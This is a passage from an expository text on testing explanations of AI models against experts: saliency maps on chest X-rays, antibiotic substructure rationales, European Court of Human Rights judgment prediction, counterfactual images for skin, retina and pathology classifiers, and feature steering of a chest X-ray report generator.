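The other measure was the hit rate, the share of maps whose brightest pixel lay inside the radiologists' outline. A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In one example, the IoU was only 0.078, but the brightest pixel was inside the outline.

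Grad-CAM generally did best, yet it was clearly worse than the second group of radiologists. The published version puts the average gap in overlap at 24.0%. (The July 2022 preprint, from which the other figures come, has 26.6%.) The hit rate was 29.4% lower. The results varied widely by finding:

- For lung lesions, which are often small, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists'.
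- For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the model detected them almost perfectly (AUC 0.969), but the brightest pixel was on the device only 36% of the time.
- For consolidation, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists'.

The gaps were largest for small, scattered and irregular findings, as expected from a method that enlarges a coarse grid. The researchers note that they can't tell whether a poor map comes from the method or the model. If a model detects a collapsed lung from the drain used to treat it, a faithful map marks the drain and gets a low score. The comparison therefore measures faithfulness only if the model relies on the same features as the radiologists.

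Researchers still use these outlines, for instance in *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which tests how well multimodal language models locate findings. Grad-CAM has done better in other comparisons. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (February 2026), its maps had an average IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images, and the brightest point was inside the outline 91% of the time. The few misses were mostly faint nodules or nodules under 3 mm. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched their gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other. But radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule things out, so a map that follows their gaze may not show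 what decided the diagnosis.

Even a map that marks the right place does not show which feature the model used there. A mark over the base of the lung could reflect fluid, infection, a rib or the edge of the heart. In *PulmoX-Net*, from May 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 maps from chest X-rays that the model had classified correctly. They rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average, but noted attention to visible artifacts in 9%. The review left out misclassified images, where a doctor would most need an informative map. Two studies from October 2026, *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* and *EffAtt-LungNet*, published maps without expert outlines to compare them with. Both acknowledge that a plausible location does not establish which features the model used.

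### Substructures in the search for antibiotics

Chemists draw a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and a graph neural network can take that drawing as its input. Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, used such networks to look for compounds that stop *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound and blood infections, without harming human cells:

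1. They measured the antibiotic activity and toxicity of 39,312 compounds and trained networks on the results.
2. They used the networks to score 12,076,365 compounds.
3. For compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, they searched for a rationale, a small piece of the molecule that the network still scores as active by itself.
4. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory.

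The search in the third step prunes the molecule a little at a time. There are too many possible ways to prune it to try them all, so Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on the cuts that have worked best so far. The remaining piece is more useful to a chemist than a molecule whose atoms are shaded from pale to dark. She can check whether the piece occurs in known antibiotics, whether it is likely to react with human proteins, and which other compounds contain it.

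Active compounds were more common in the structural classes that came from the rationales. One class worked against two drug-resistant types of bacteria, MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and reduced the number of bacteria in mice with MRSA skin or thigh infections.

This is the strongest confirmation that any explanation in these three professions has received, but it mainly confirms the chemistry. Compounds with this structure kill bacteria, whatever the network relied on, and that matters more to someone who wants a new antibiotic. The evidence about the network is that it gave the isolated piece a high score during the search. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a fragment of a molecule is unlike the complete compounds in the training data.

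A substructure rationale also marks which part of a compound accounts for its activity without explaining how the compound works. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" for a mechanism that the rationale could not have shown: the compounds break down the proton motive force, a gradient across the bacterial membrane that the cell needs to store energy.

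*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a May 2026 review, contrasts this work with the earlier discovery of halicin, an antibiotic candidate that a neural network found without giving any substructure as the reason for its prediction. The review says halicin lacked a mechanistic explanation and cites its low similarity to known antibiotics (about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1). This is odd evidence, because low similarity only shows that halicin was new. According to the Broad Institute, halicin seems to work in much the same way as the new class. The rationales have a more modest but still valuable advantage in helping chemists choose which compounds to test next.

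### Paragraphs in human rights cases

The European Court of Human Rights decides complaints by individuals against states. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained language models on about 11,000 of its judgments to predict from the facts of a case whether the court found a violation. They used integrated gradients to score each word and combined the scores by paragraph. For each case, they took as many top-scoring paragraphs as a legal expert had marked as relevant, and counted how many the expert had also marked.

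| Share of the model's top paragraphs that the expert also marked | Any violation? | Which articles? |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs in random order | 28% | 37% |
| Ordinary model | 30% | 40% |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 32% | 42% |
| Also trained to ignore known distractions | 34% | 46% |

The ordinary model's paragraphs were hardly better than random ones. Each column covers only 50 marked cases, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the first gain of two points could easily be chance.

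The explanation was in how the court drafts its documents. More than a third of the training cases for the first task were complaints that the court had rejected on formal grounds, which the dataset counted as "no violation". Their texts nearly always begin with a stock sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In the other cases, this information is in a separate section that contains the first numbered paragraphs and that the dataset leaves out. The model could therefore recognise a rejected complaint by its low paragraph numbers. When the researchers removed the numbers from the test cases, the ordinary model's F1 fell from 81 to 51.

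The word "represented" was another giveaway. Inserting it into the facts of a case where the court had found a violation flipped the prediction. A lawyer who saw "represented" marked on a map might reasonably have concluded that the prediction depended on whether applicants had a lawyer. Finding the real reason required both an experiment on the text and knowledge of the court's drafting habits.

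Santosh and colleagues tried to repair the model as well as explain it. They found suspicious words with simple decision trees and asked an expert on the court to pick out the legally irrelevant ones. They then added small networks that used the model's internal representation to guess those words, the length of the text and the country concerned, and trained the model to make these guesses fail. This improved the agreement with the expert's paragraphs but barely changed the F1 on the first task, which was 81.5 afterwards, so F1 alone would not have shown that anything was wrong with the original model.

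Agreement was still below 50% on every task. Part of the gap may come from disagreement among lawyers, but Santosh and colleagues knew of no measurement of how much experts would agree. Some of the same researchers later asked two human rights lawyers to mark the same cases (*From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The two lawyers agreed only weakly with each other, and the models agreed little with either. Low agreement with one lawyer is therefore poor evidence of a bad model, but the "represented" experiment is good evidence regardless of the lawyers' opinions.

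### Maps that survive a scrambled network

A saliency map can look right even if it has very little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the map each time. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change.

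When the researchers scrambled the network's layers, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not change, nor did maps that combined this method with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients fell in between. The bird in the picture was still visible after many layers had been scrambled, but the signs of the marks, which show whether they count for or against the prediction, had become unrelated to the originals. A viewer might not notice this because many displays show only the strength of a mark.

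The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the heart and the border of any dense patch, so a radiologist might well approve of the result.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to the scrambling. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test can mislead. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images were made with several objects, only one of which determined the label. In ordinary photographs with one main object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the same place.

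Binder and colleagues make two further objections. First, the test measures how much a map changes. Two maps of pure noise have nothing in common, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score. Second, scrambling the top of a network leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the grass, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map must leave the grass unmarked both before and after the scrambling. The researchers also covered the highest-scoring regions of images with blurred copies and measured how much the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better on this test than plain or integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the scrambling test.

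These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They don't fully justify trusting a map that stays the same when every layer is random, because no intact lower layers remain to explain the result. The scrambling test seems most useful as a minimum requirement, much like the tests of SAE labels that use random networks.

### When methods disagree

Different methods can also mark different parts of the same image. Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, compared five of them on three networks that look for breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. The measure of plausibility was the overlap with pathologists' outlines on 2,847 patches. To measure faithfulness, the study replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the image's average colour in 100 steps and averaged the drop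 in the predicted probability:

AOPC = (1/K) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x̃ₖ)], with K = 100

Here f(x) is the original probability and f(x̃ₖ) the probability after step k.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists (IoU, best network) | Faithfulness (AOPC, average of three networks) | Seconds per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
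| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM to better handle several separate spots. LIME hides random regions of the image and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores.

So the method that pathologists would find most convincing was not the most faithful. The conflict is mild, though, because the methods other than SHAP rank in the same order in both columns, and SHAP's overlap was not significantly lower than Grad-CAM++'s (p = 0.12).

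The methods' agreement with each other, measured by the Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas), ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. This equals an IoU of roughly 0.35 to 0.55, so even the most similar pair shared only about half of the area that either marked. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. When a patch consists entirely of tumour, hiding one region barely changes the prediction, so LIME gives every region a low weight, while Grad-CAM++ still marks the tissue strongly.

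Costa da Silva suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two of the three most similar methods mark, and treating the rest as doubtful. This would filter out the quirks of single methods, but not errors that the methods share, such as a tendency to follow cell outlines whether or not the network uses them.

The study also argues that the networks must have learned real pathology, because the more accurate ones produced maps closer to the pathologists' outlines (a rank correlation of 0.81 across 15 combinations of method and network). But these combinations come from only three networks, too few to establish a trend.

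Testing the marked region directly would give more information about a single case. If covering the marked cells sharply lowers the predicted probability of cancer, the network depends on something in that region. Whatever covers the cells has to look realistic, however, because a network that has never seen a grey square in lymph node tissue may respond to the square itself.

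## Generating altered inputs and asking experts to name the difference

If an attribution map highlights an entire mole, a dermatologist doesn't know whether the model responded to its colour, its border or the number of shades in it. A counterfactual, which is an input altered until the prediction changes, can tell her more. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a human rights case was a counterfactual made by hand. Photographs are harder to edit convincingly, so researchers train a second network, called a generator, to alter them, and then ask experts what changed.

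### The three aims of training

The generator G takes an image x and a target prediction t, such as a 95% probability of melanoma, and draws a new image x′ = G(x, t). The new image should look realistic, stay close to x and get the target prediction from the classifier f. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis, combines these aims in one loss. In simplified notation, it is the average over many images and targets of

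L = λ₁L_real + λ₂L_close + λ₃L_target

with

- L_real = −D(x′)
- L_close = ‖x − G(x, f(x))‖₁ + ‖x − G(x′, f(x))‖₁
- L_target = KL(t ‖ f(x′))

D is a third network, the discriminator, trained at the same time to give real photographs high scores and generated ones low scores. L_real therefore falls as x′ gets harder to tell from a real photograph.

L_close adds up differences between pixels. Its first part requires the generator to return the same image when given a request for the prediction that image already gets. Its second part requires the generator to be able to turn x′ back into x. Nothing in the loss compares x with x′ directly, so the generator can make a large change as long as it can undo it.

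KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the classifier's prediction is from the target. For a target of 0.95, the divergence is 0.49 if the classifier predicts 0.5 and 0.02 if it predicts 0.9.

DeGrave set the balancing weights λ₁ and λ₃ to 1 and lowered λ₂ from 100, the value in the method's original publication, to 3, judging by eye when the changes had become perceptible. A counterfactual of this kind is therefore deliberately larger than the smallest change that moves the prediction, so that people can see it.

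### Five skin-cancer classifiers

In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this method in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* to audit how five classifiers tell melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) were smartphone apps, DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC was a smaller copy of a competition winner. The researchers trained two generators for each classifier, one for ordinary photographs and one for dermoscopic images, which are taken through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers.

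From each original, the generator drew one version with a target of 0.05 and one with a target of 0.95. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other and not with the original. To see why, suppose the generator makes all skin slightly pinker, whatever the target. Next to the original, an altered image would look pinker, and a dermatologist would wrongly conclude that pinkness affects the prediction. In a pair of altered images, this habit cancels out:

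(x + m + h) − (x + b + h) = m − b

Here m is the change towards malignant, b is the change towards benign, and h is the habit. The protection fails if the generator has a different habit in each direction, as happened in a study of retinal images described below.

The audit went as follows:

1. The researchers kept an original only if, for all five classifiers, the two versions fell on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold and had no visible artifacts. They used 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which makes 960 pairs.
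2. Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs independently and in random order. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version was meant to look malignant.
3. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like a melanoma and then listed what differed.
4. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list, from which the dermatologists could choose for the remaining pairs or to which they could add.

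Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist spent roughly 24 hours on the audit. Both also co-authored the study, which makes the blinding particularly important.

#### Agreement

The researchers measured how far each dermatologist agreed with each classifier about which image looked more malignant, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. With two images to choose from, chance agreement is about 0.5, so agreeing on 80% of pairs would give a κ of 0.6. The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers. The exception was ModelDerm, whose κ was negative on dermoscopic images, a type it had never been trained on. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists, although other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with experts was not a reliable sign of a good classifier.

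The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute differed and in which direction, but not on how often it differed. The directions are therefore more trustworthy than the frequencies.

#### What the dermatologists found

| Attribute | Version in which it was stronger | Do dermatologists use it to diagnose melanoma? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
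| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Yes |
| Irregular network of pigment | Malignant (DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD) | Yes |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Not in guidelines, but may indicate sun damage |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in photographs | No |
| Texture of the surrounding skin | Benign (Scanoma and ModelDerm) | No |
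| Pinker colour balance | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma | No |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant | No |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in most pairs. The researchers also used three methods to make attribution maps for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, but they learned little from the maps except that the classifier may focus on the lesion.

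### Does the classifier use what the dermatologists saw?

The 2023 preprint stated that three of the classifiers "base their decisions in part on" irregular pigment networks. The revised version in DeGrave's thesis states only that the counterfactuals for those classifiers showed such networks. The revision is more accurate because the generator usually changes several things at once. In one pair made for Scanoma, the predicted probability was 0.08 for the benign version and 0.94 for the malignant one. The malignant version had a darker lesion and more brown spots on the surrounding skin, and either change might explain most of the increase.

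A generator can also change something the classifier ignores. In the method's original form, the discriminator compared an altered image with real images that get the target prediction. If melanoma patients often have freckled skin, adding freckles would help an image pass as a melanoma, even if the classifier ignored them. DeGrave and colleagues therefore made the discriminator compare altered images with real images of every kind.

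To test this change, they trained a classifier on ordinary images and then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The original method altered the dot, which would have misled anyone looking at the images, while the new one left it unchanged. This is good evidence that the correction works, but medical attributes are harder to separate than a dot in a corner. If dark lesions nearly always contain several colours, a dark lesion of a single colour would look unrealistic, and even the new discriminator would penalize it.

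In the strongest check, the researchers used a formula to shift only the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower scores and Scanoma gave them higher scores, as the pairs had suggested. DeepDerm's scores changed most, falling by 0.17 on average, although the dermatologists had noted pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs. How often experts notice an attribute is therefore a poor measure of how much it affects the prediction.

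This check covers only colour, because the researchers had no reliable way to add a pigment network without changing anything else. Even brightness was difficult to test, because "darker surrounding skin" could mean a patient with darker skin, a shadow or an underexposed photograph, and the results varied considerably between three ways of changing the brightness. The audit gives reason to suspect that some classifiers treat dark skin as a sign of cancer, but it doesn't prove it.

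An attribute missing from the table may still matter to a classifier. DeGrave notes that generators of this type may rarely change the size of a lesion. Dermatologists worry about large moles, but the audit can't show whether the classifiers also respond to size.

### One attribute at a time

Google's StylEx method deals with mixed changes by varying one attribute at a time. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) explain in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* that its generator learns to reproduce both the image and the classifier's prediction for it. The software then ranks attributes by how much changing each one affects the classifier's prediction, and shows experts the most influential ones as short animations. The researchers applied it to eight prediction tasks using photographs of the outer eye and retina, and chest X-rays.

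The researchers first checked that the method could find signs doctors already know. It found spoke-like opacities for cataracts and an enlarged left ventricle for abnormal chest X-rays. This shows that the method can recover real signs, but not that the less familiar attributes it finds are also real.

A panel of clinicians, social scientists and other experts interpreted the attributes and sorted them into four groups:

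- known associations
- associations in the clinical literature that could warrant further statistical examination
- new associations worth investigating
- associations probably due to confounding or another bias

The last group shows why the panel was not limited to doctors. A classifier that estimated haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, from photographs of the eye predicted lower levels when eyeliner was thicker. Women wear more make-up and tend to have less haemoglobin than men. Anyone can see that the eyeliner has changed, but working out why it matters requires knowing both who wears eyeliner and who is anaemic. The explanation may well be faithful, even though no doctor would find eyeliner plausible as a sign of disease.

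In another case, a classifier that predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays responded to what looked like lower collarbones. Collarbones appear in a different position when the patient is X-rayed in bed instead of standing. The researchers found that the mix of the two kinds of X-ray in their data differed by race in the direction that would explain the result. This makes the patient's position a credible explanation, though repeating the analysis on standing patients alone would test it more directly.

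StylEx separates attributes better than a generator that changes everything together, but the attributes are those its generator has learned, so one may combine several things that an expert would list separately, such as thicker eyeliner and darker lashes. Lang and Cole-Lewis present the attributes as hypotheses and say that the method does not establish causality.

### Changes too small to see

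Changes too small for a person to notice can alter an image classifier's prediction. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with a classifier for diabetic retinopathy. They generated altered images with a diffusion model, which adds noise to a photograph and then removes it in small steps. At each step, the software adjusts the image towards the target prediction and back towards the original.

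When the researchers used the ordinary classifier alone to turn images of healthy eyes into diseased ones, the new lesions were hardly noticeable. They therefore trained a second, "robust" classifier to resist imperceptible changes, and used it to guide the generator only in directions close to those of the first classifier. This produced clear lesions, including some that looked like microaneurysms and small haemorrhages.

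This gives an ophthalmologist visible lesions to name, but it makes the explanation less faithful to the first classifier, because the lesions partly reflect what the robust classifier has learned. The robust classifier is also less accurate (a balanced accuracy of 74% against 81%). The barely altered image may explain the more accurate classifier more faithfully, although an expert could not use it.

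#### Whether ophthalmologists could tell

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw sets of three retinal photographs, two real and one generated, and had to pick out the generated one. They were right 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. With an older method, the ophthalmologists picked out the generated image 90.4% of the time.

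In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs as healthy or diseased. They graded 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the researchers had selected generated images that more than five participants in the first test had taken for real, so the 78% applies only to the generator's more convincing images.

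These tests show that the images look like real eyes and that the lesions are recognisable, but not that the classifier relies on those lesions. A diffusion model trained on thousands of images of diseased eyes can draw a convincing haemorrhage with only slight guidance from the classifier, so a more realistic image makes an explanation more plausible but not necessarily more faithful to the classifier.

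#### The generator's habits

Participants spotted generated healthy eyes more easily than generated diseased ones, perhaps because the generator smooths the retina when it removes lesions. Showing experts a pair of opposing images would not cancel out this smoothing, because it occurs only in the healthy image. An expert comparing the two would report "smoother retina" as something the classifier associates with health.

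The generator did worse on optical coherence tomography, which images the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists recognized 66.7% of the generated healthy scans as generated. In scans of badly diseased eyes, the generator tended to fill the cavities with normal-looking tissue but leave the retina at its abnormal thickness. Ilanchezian and colleagues consider two possible explanations. The generator may have been unable to redraw the layers, or the classifier may ignore thickness and so not have guided the generator to change it. An ophthalmologist could not tell which is correct by looking at the scans.

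With a strong pull towards the original image, 27% of attempts to make a diseased eye look healthy failed to change the classifier's prediction. A weaker pull reduced this to 6%, but weakening it further changed the blood vessels considerably. Some vessels became straighter, which might reflect a real sign of diabetic damage that the classifier had learned, or might only mean that the generator was less constrained.

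### Testing altered tissue on other classifiers

Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, applied diffusion models to small tiles cut from tumour slides. Their tool, MoPaDi, converts a tile into a list z of 512 numbers, changes the list and draws a new tile from the result:

ẑ = z + α × 512 × d, with d = ∇s(z)

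Here s is the classifier's score for the target class, d is the direction in which that score rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The arithmetic resembles steering, but it produces an altered tile that a pathologist can look at. The classifier has to work from the same 512 numbers, so unlike the dermatology study's method, MoPaDi can't audit an app already on sale.

The main test concerned microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that doctors look for in bowel cancer. Three pathologists viewed 52 sequences, each running from an original tile to its most altered version, and ticked the features they saw at each end. Glands disappeared and solid growth and mucus increased as the tiles shifted towards high instability. Pathologists already associate these changes with instability.

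This is weaker evidence than the dermatologists' lists. The pathologists chose from a prepared checklist of relevant features, and the published summary counts a feature as present if any one of them ticked it. They also compared each altered tile with its original, so the differences they saw could include artifacts of the generator. In a separate test across several cancers, four raters recognised 58.3% of generated tiles as synthetic.

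Žigutytė and colleagues partly addressed this with two further checks. First, they gave the altered tiles to three classifiers built on other pathology networks. The predictions of all three shifted in the intended direction, so an invisible quirk of one network is unlikely to explain the result. But all four classifiers learned from the same patients and labels, so a misleading pattern in that data could affect all of them.

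The second check separated tissue from stain. Many altered tiles had visibly changed colour, probably because hospitals stain their slides differently. The researchers made one hybrid with the original's tissue and the altered tile's stain, and another the other way round. They used Shapley values to divide the change in the classifier's score between tissue and stain. When tiles were altered towards high instability, the score rose by a median of 8.9, with medians of 7.4 from tissue and 1.1 from stain (medians need not add up). So the prediction depended mostly on tissue, as far as the software could separate the two. The calculation doesn't show whether the glands, the mucus or something else was responsible.

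The classifier was only moderately good, with an average AUC of 0.73 in cross-validation and 0.67 on slides from another collection. A pathologist who saw textbook signs of instability appear in the altered images might easily overestimate it.

Features that stay the same can be informative too. When MoPaDi changed squamous lung cancers into adenocarcinomas, some tiles kept clearly squamous features even though the prediction had changed. The classifier may therefore give those features less weight than a pathologist would.

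### Altered molecules

Chemists have an easier task in one respect, because they can state the difference between two molecules exactly. A simple program can make many small random edits to the text code for a molecule, run the results through the model, keep the molecules that get a different prediction and show the chemist the most similar ones. A common measure of similarity is the Tanimoto coefficient:

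T = (substructures that both molecules contain) / (substructures that either contains)

If two molecules share 30 substructures and have 40 between them, T is 0.75.

Suppose a model predicts that a molecule can't pass from the blood into the brain, and the closest counterfactuals all replace its carboxylic acid group. This would make chemical sense, because the group usually carries a charge in the body and charged molecules cross poorly.

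This method doesn't train a generator against a discriminator, so there is no generator to introduce changes that experts can't see. Its random edits can still produce molecules that nobody could make, or that are so unlike the training data that the prediction means little. Attributes also change together, as they do in skin. Replacing the acid with an ester removes the charge, but also makes the molecule less polar and slightly larger. A chemist could separate these effects by trying an amide, which is polar but normally uncharged. If the model still predicts that the molecule can't reach the brain, it is probably responding to something other than the charge.

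## Reporting what an intervention inside a model changed

An intervention changes something inside the model while the input stays the same, unlike a chemist's edit to the input molecule, such as replacing an acid group with an amide. The expert can then compare two outputs, such as reports on the same X-ray written with and without the change. A radiologist can read both reports without knowing anything about activations, but she needs an accurate account of what was done to the model, and the feature's label alone doesn't provide one.

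### Steering, ablation and clamping

Let h be the activation, d the feature's direction (with length 1) and c the feature's current strength. The usual interventions are

- steering: h′ = h + αd
- ablation: h′ = h − cd
- clamping: h′ = h + (s − c)d

Steering adds the same amount of the feature, α, to every input. Ablation removes whatever amount is present. Clamping sets the amount to a fixed value, s.

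In the note about penicillin, steering with α = 3 raised the allergy feature from 2 to 5, and clamping with s = 5 would do the same. But if the feature starts at 0 in a note that doesn't mention an allergy, steering raises it to 3, clamping raises it to 5, and ablation changes nothing. A physician who hears only that researchers "turned up the allergy feature" can't tell how far they moved it from the value the model would normally compute.

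Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2, the model that drafts chest X-ray reports, by adding αd to the activation of every token at a middle layer, both in the prompt and in the report the model was writing. They tried strengths from 1 to 100 and chose 10 and −10, which made noticeable changes without moving the model too far from its normal range. Activations at that layer have an average length of about 22, so if the direction has length 1, as is usual, a strength of 10 is a large change, nearly half the average length.

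### Why a label does not predict the effect

A feature's label describes the inputs that activate it. The effect of strengthening the feature depends on later layers, which the labeller does not examine. Suppose the hospital's model uses its allergy feature only to decide whether to ask about allergies. Strengthening it might stop the model from asking without changing the prescription, even though "penicillin allergy" is a correct label.

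Bouzid and colleagues removed some well-labelled features before steering because those features represented the model's input rather than anything it might write. One responded to prompts with an empty "comparison" section. Among the features they kept, they saw no strong association between the label's score and the success of steering. Nearly all of these labels scored well, so this is weak evidence about labels in general, but it does mean a radiologist can't use the score to choose between two well-labelled features.

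How often a feature was active in the training data predicted on-target change somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.40, across 50 features). Features that responded well to strengthening also tended to respond well to weakening (0.90, across 67 features).

A feature's effect can differ greatly from its label. When the researchers weakened a feature labelled "Pacemaker presence and description in chest imaging reports", the report still described the pacemaker in the same words but no longer mentioned mild calcification of the aorta.

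### Measuring on-target and off-target change

To measure effects on this scale, Bouzid and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge. It received the feature's label, the original report and the steered report, and gave two scores from 0 to 1:

- The on-target score measures how far the report changed in the direction of the label.
- The off-target score measures how far the rest of the report changed.

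The judge had instructions to ignore wording and order and compare only the information. The researchers counted any score above 0.1 as a change, so each pair of reports falls into one of four groups: on-target change only, off-target change only, both, or neither.

The scores depend on the feature's label. If the label is wrong, even a consistent effect will count as off-target, so a high off-target rate may mean that the intervention is messy or that the feature is mislabeled. The judge also can't see the X-ray, so neither score measures whether the new report is correct.

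### Results on 7,906 chest X-ray studies

The researchers steered 67 features, one at a time, on 7,906 studies (a study is one examination, which may include several images). Looking for the best case, they started with features whose labels scored above 0.85, then added others that were active more often because early results suggested these would steer better.

Even so, off-target change was more common than on-target change. The best feature produced purely on-target change in only 11.3% of studies. Across all features, the judge found no change in about 35% of cases. For the features labelled rib fractures, scoliosis and telephone notification, more than half of the reports changed in ways unrelated to the label, and almost none changed in the intended way.

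Some of these figures make steering look worse than it is. If a report already describes fluid around both lungs, strengthening the effusion feature should not change it, and the judge will record no change. This problem is more common when weakening a feature, since most findings are absent from most reports. Some original reports contained little more than "No significant interval change", so a more detailed steered report counted as a large off-target change. The researchers also steered every token by the same amount, and they suggest that choosing which tokens to change, and by how much, might work better.

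The feature with the best result also shows that an on-target change can be medically wrong. Its label describes clear lungs with no sign of disease. In one published example, the original report described a new opacity in the right lung that was "concerning for pneumonia". After steering, the report described clear lungs and was otherwise unchanged. The judge gave this a perfect 1.0 for on-target change and 0.0 for off-target change, but a radiologist would call it a missed pneumonia.

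### Two examples, written for a radiologist

In the first example, the researchers strengthened a feature for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. The label had an F1 of 0.84.

| | Original report | Steered report |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | None | Small, on the left |
| Base of the left lung | Patchy opacity that may be a developing infection | Minimal streaky opacity that may be atelectasis; infection not completely excluded |
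| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | None | None |
| Heart size | Normal | Normal |

Atelectasis is lung tissue that has lost its air. It often accompanies an effusion, and Bouzid and colleagues point out that this change reflects a known clinical correlation. The judge gave the off-target change only 0.2. But infection went from the suggested explanation to one that the report could merely not rule out, which might affect whether a doctor prescribes antibiotics. A radiologist could use a statement like this:

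Researchers strengthened a feature labelled "Detection of pleural effusions on imaging studies" by 10 units while the model wrote its report on an X-ray. Although the X-ray was the same, the report now included a small left effusion and described the opacity at the left lung base as less suggestive of infection and more suggestive of atelectasis. The added effusion came from the intervention, so it is not evidence about the patient. The same intervention changed both the effusion findings and something else in 27.4% of 7,906 studies. The researchers did not count how often it made infection seem less likely.

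The second example uses the feature labelled "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery". Its label scored slightly higher, at 0.86. The original report described a small effusion on the right, with a drainage catheter in an unchanged position and no pneumothorax.

Researchers strengthened a feature labelled "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" by 10 units while the model wrote a report on the same X-ray. The new report did not mention a telephone call. It added a small right pneumothorax, a small left effusion and "tips in the esophagus", and it omitted the remarks that the right effusion and its catheter had not changed. Across 7,906 studies, more than half of the reports changed in ways that do not fit the label, and almost none changed in the way the label suggests, so the label is not a reliable way to predict what this intervention does.

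The new pneumothorax may be connected to the telephone call. Radiologists telephone a colleague when they find something urgent, and a collapsed lung is a typical reason. The feature might therefore partly represent "urgent finding", and the labeller may have happened to notice the wording about the call. We can't establish this from one report, but we could by counting which findings appear across all 7,906 studies. If most were emergencies, the feature would need a new label, and much of its off-target change would count as on-target.

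Models like MAIRA-2 sometimes invent notes about conversations with physicians, and Bouzid and colleagues hoped that steering could prevent this. Someone who relied on this feature's label would have chosen it for that purpose.

### What a checkable report contains

The two statements cover the basics, but a radiologist would need more before relying on them. A full report of an intervention would include:

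- the feature, the layer and the strength, compared with the strength the feature reaches on real cases. "10 units" means little to a radiologist, whereas "twice as strong as in a typical patient with an effusion" would tell her whether the test was realistic.
- both outputs for the same input, in full, so that she can look for changes that nobody thought to count.
- how often each kind of change occurs, with separate figures for cases where the finding was already present. A lost remark about the bones and a new pneumothorax shouldn't count equally.
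- the effect of an equally strong push in a random direction. If this adds effusions just as often, the feature has nothing to do with it.
- who chose the feature, and who judged the outputs.

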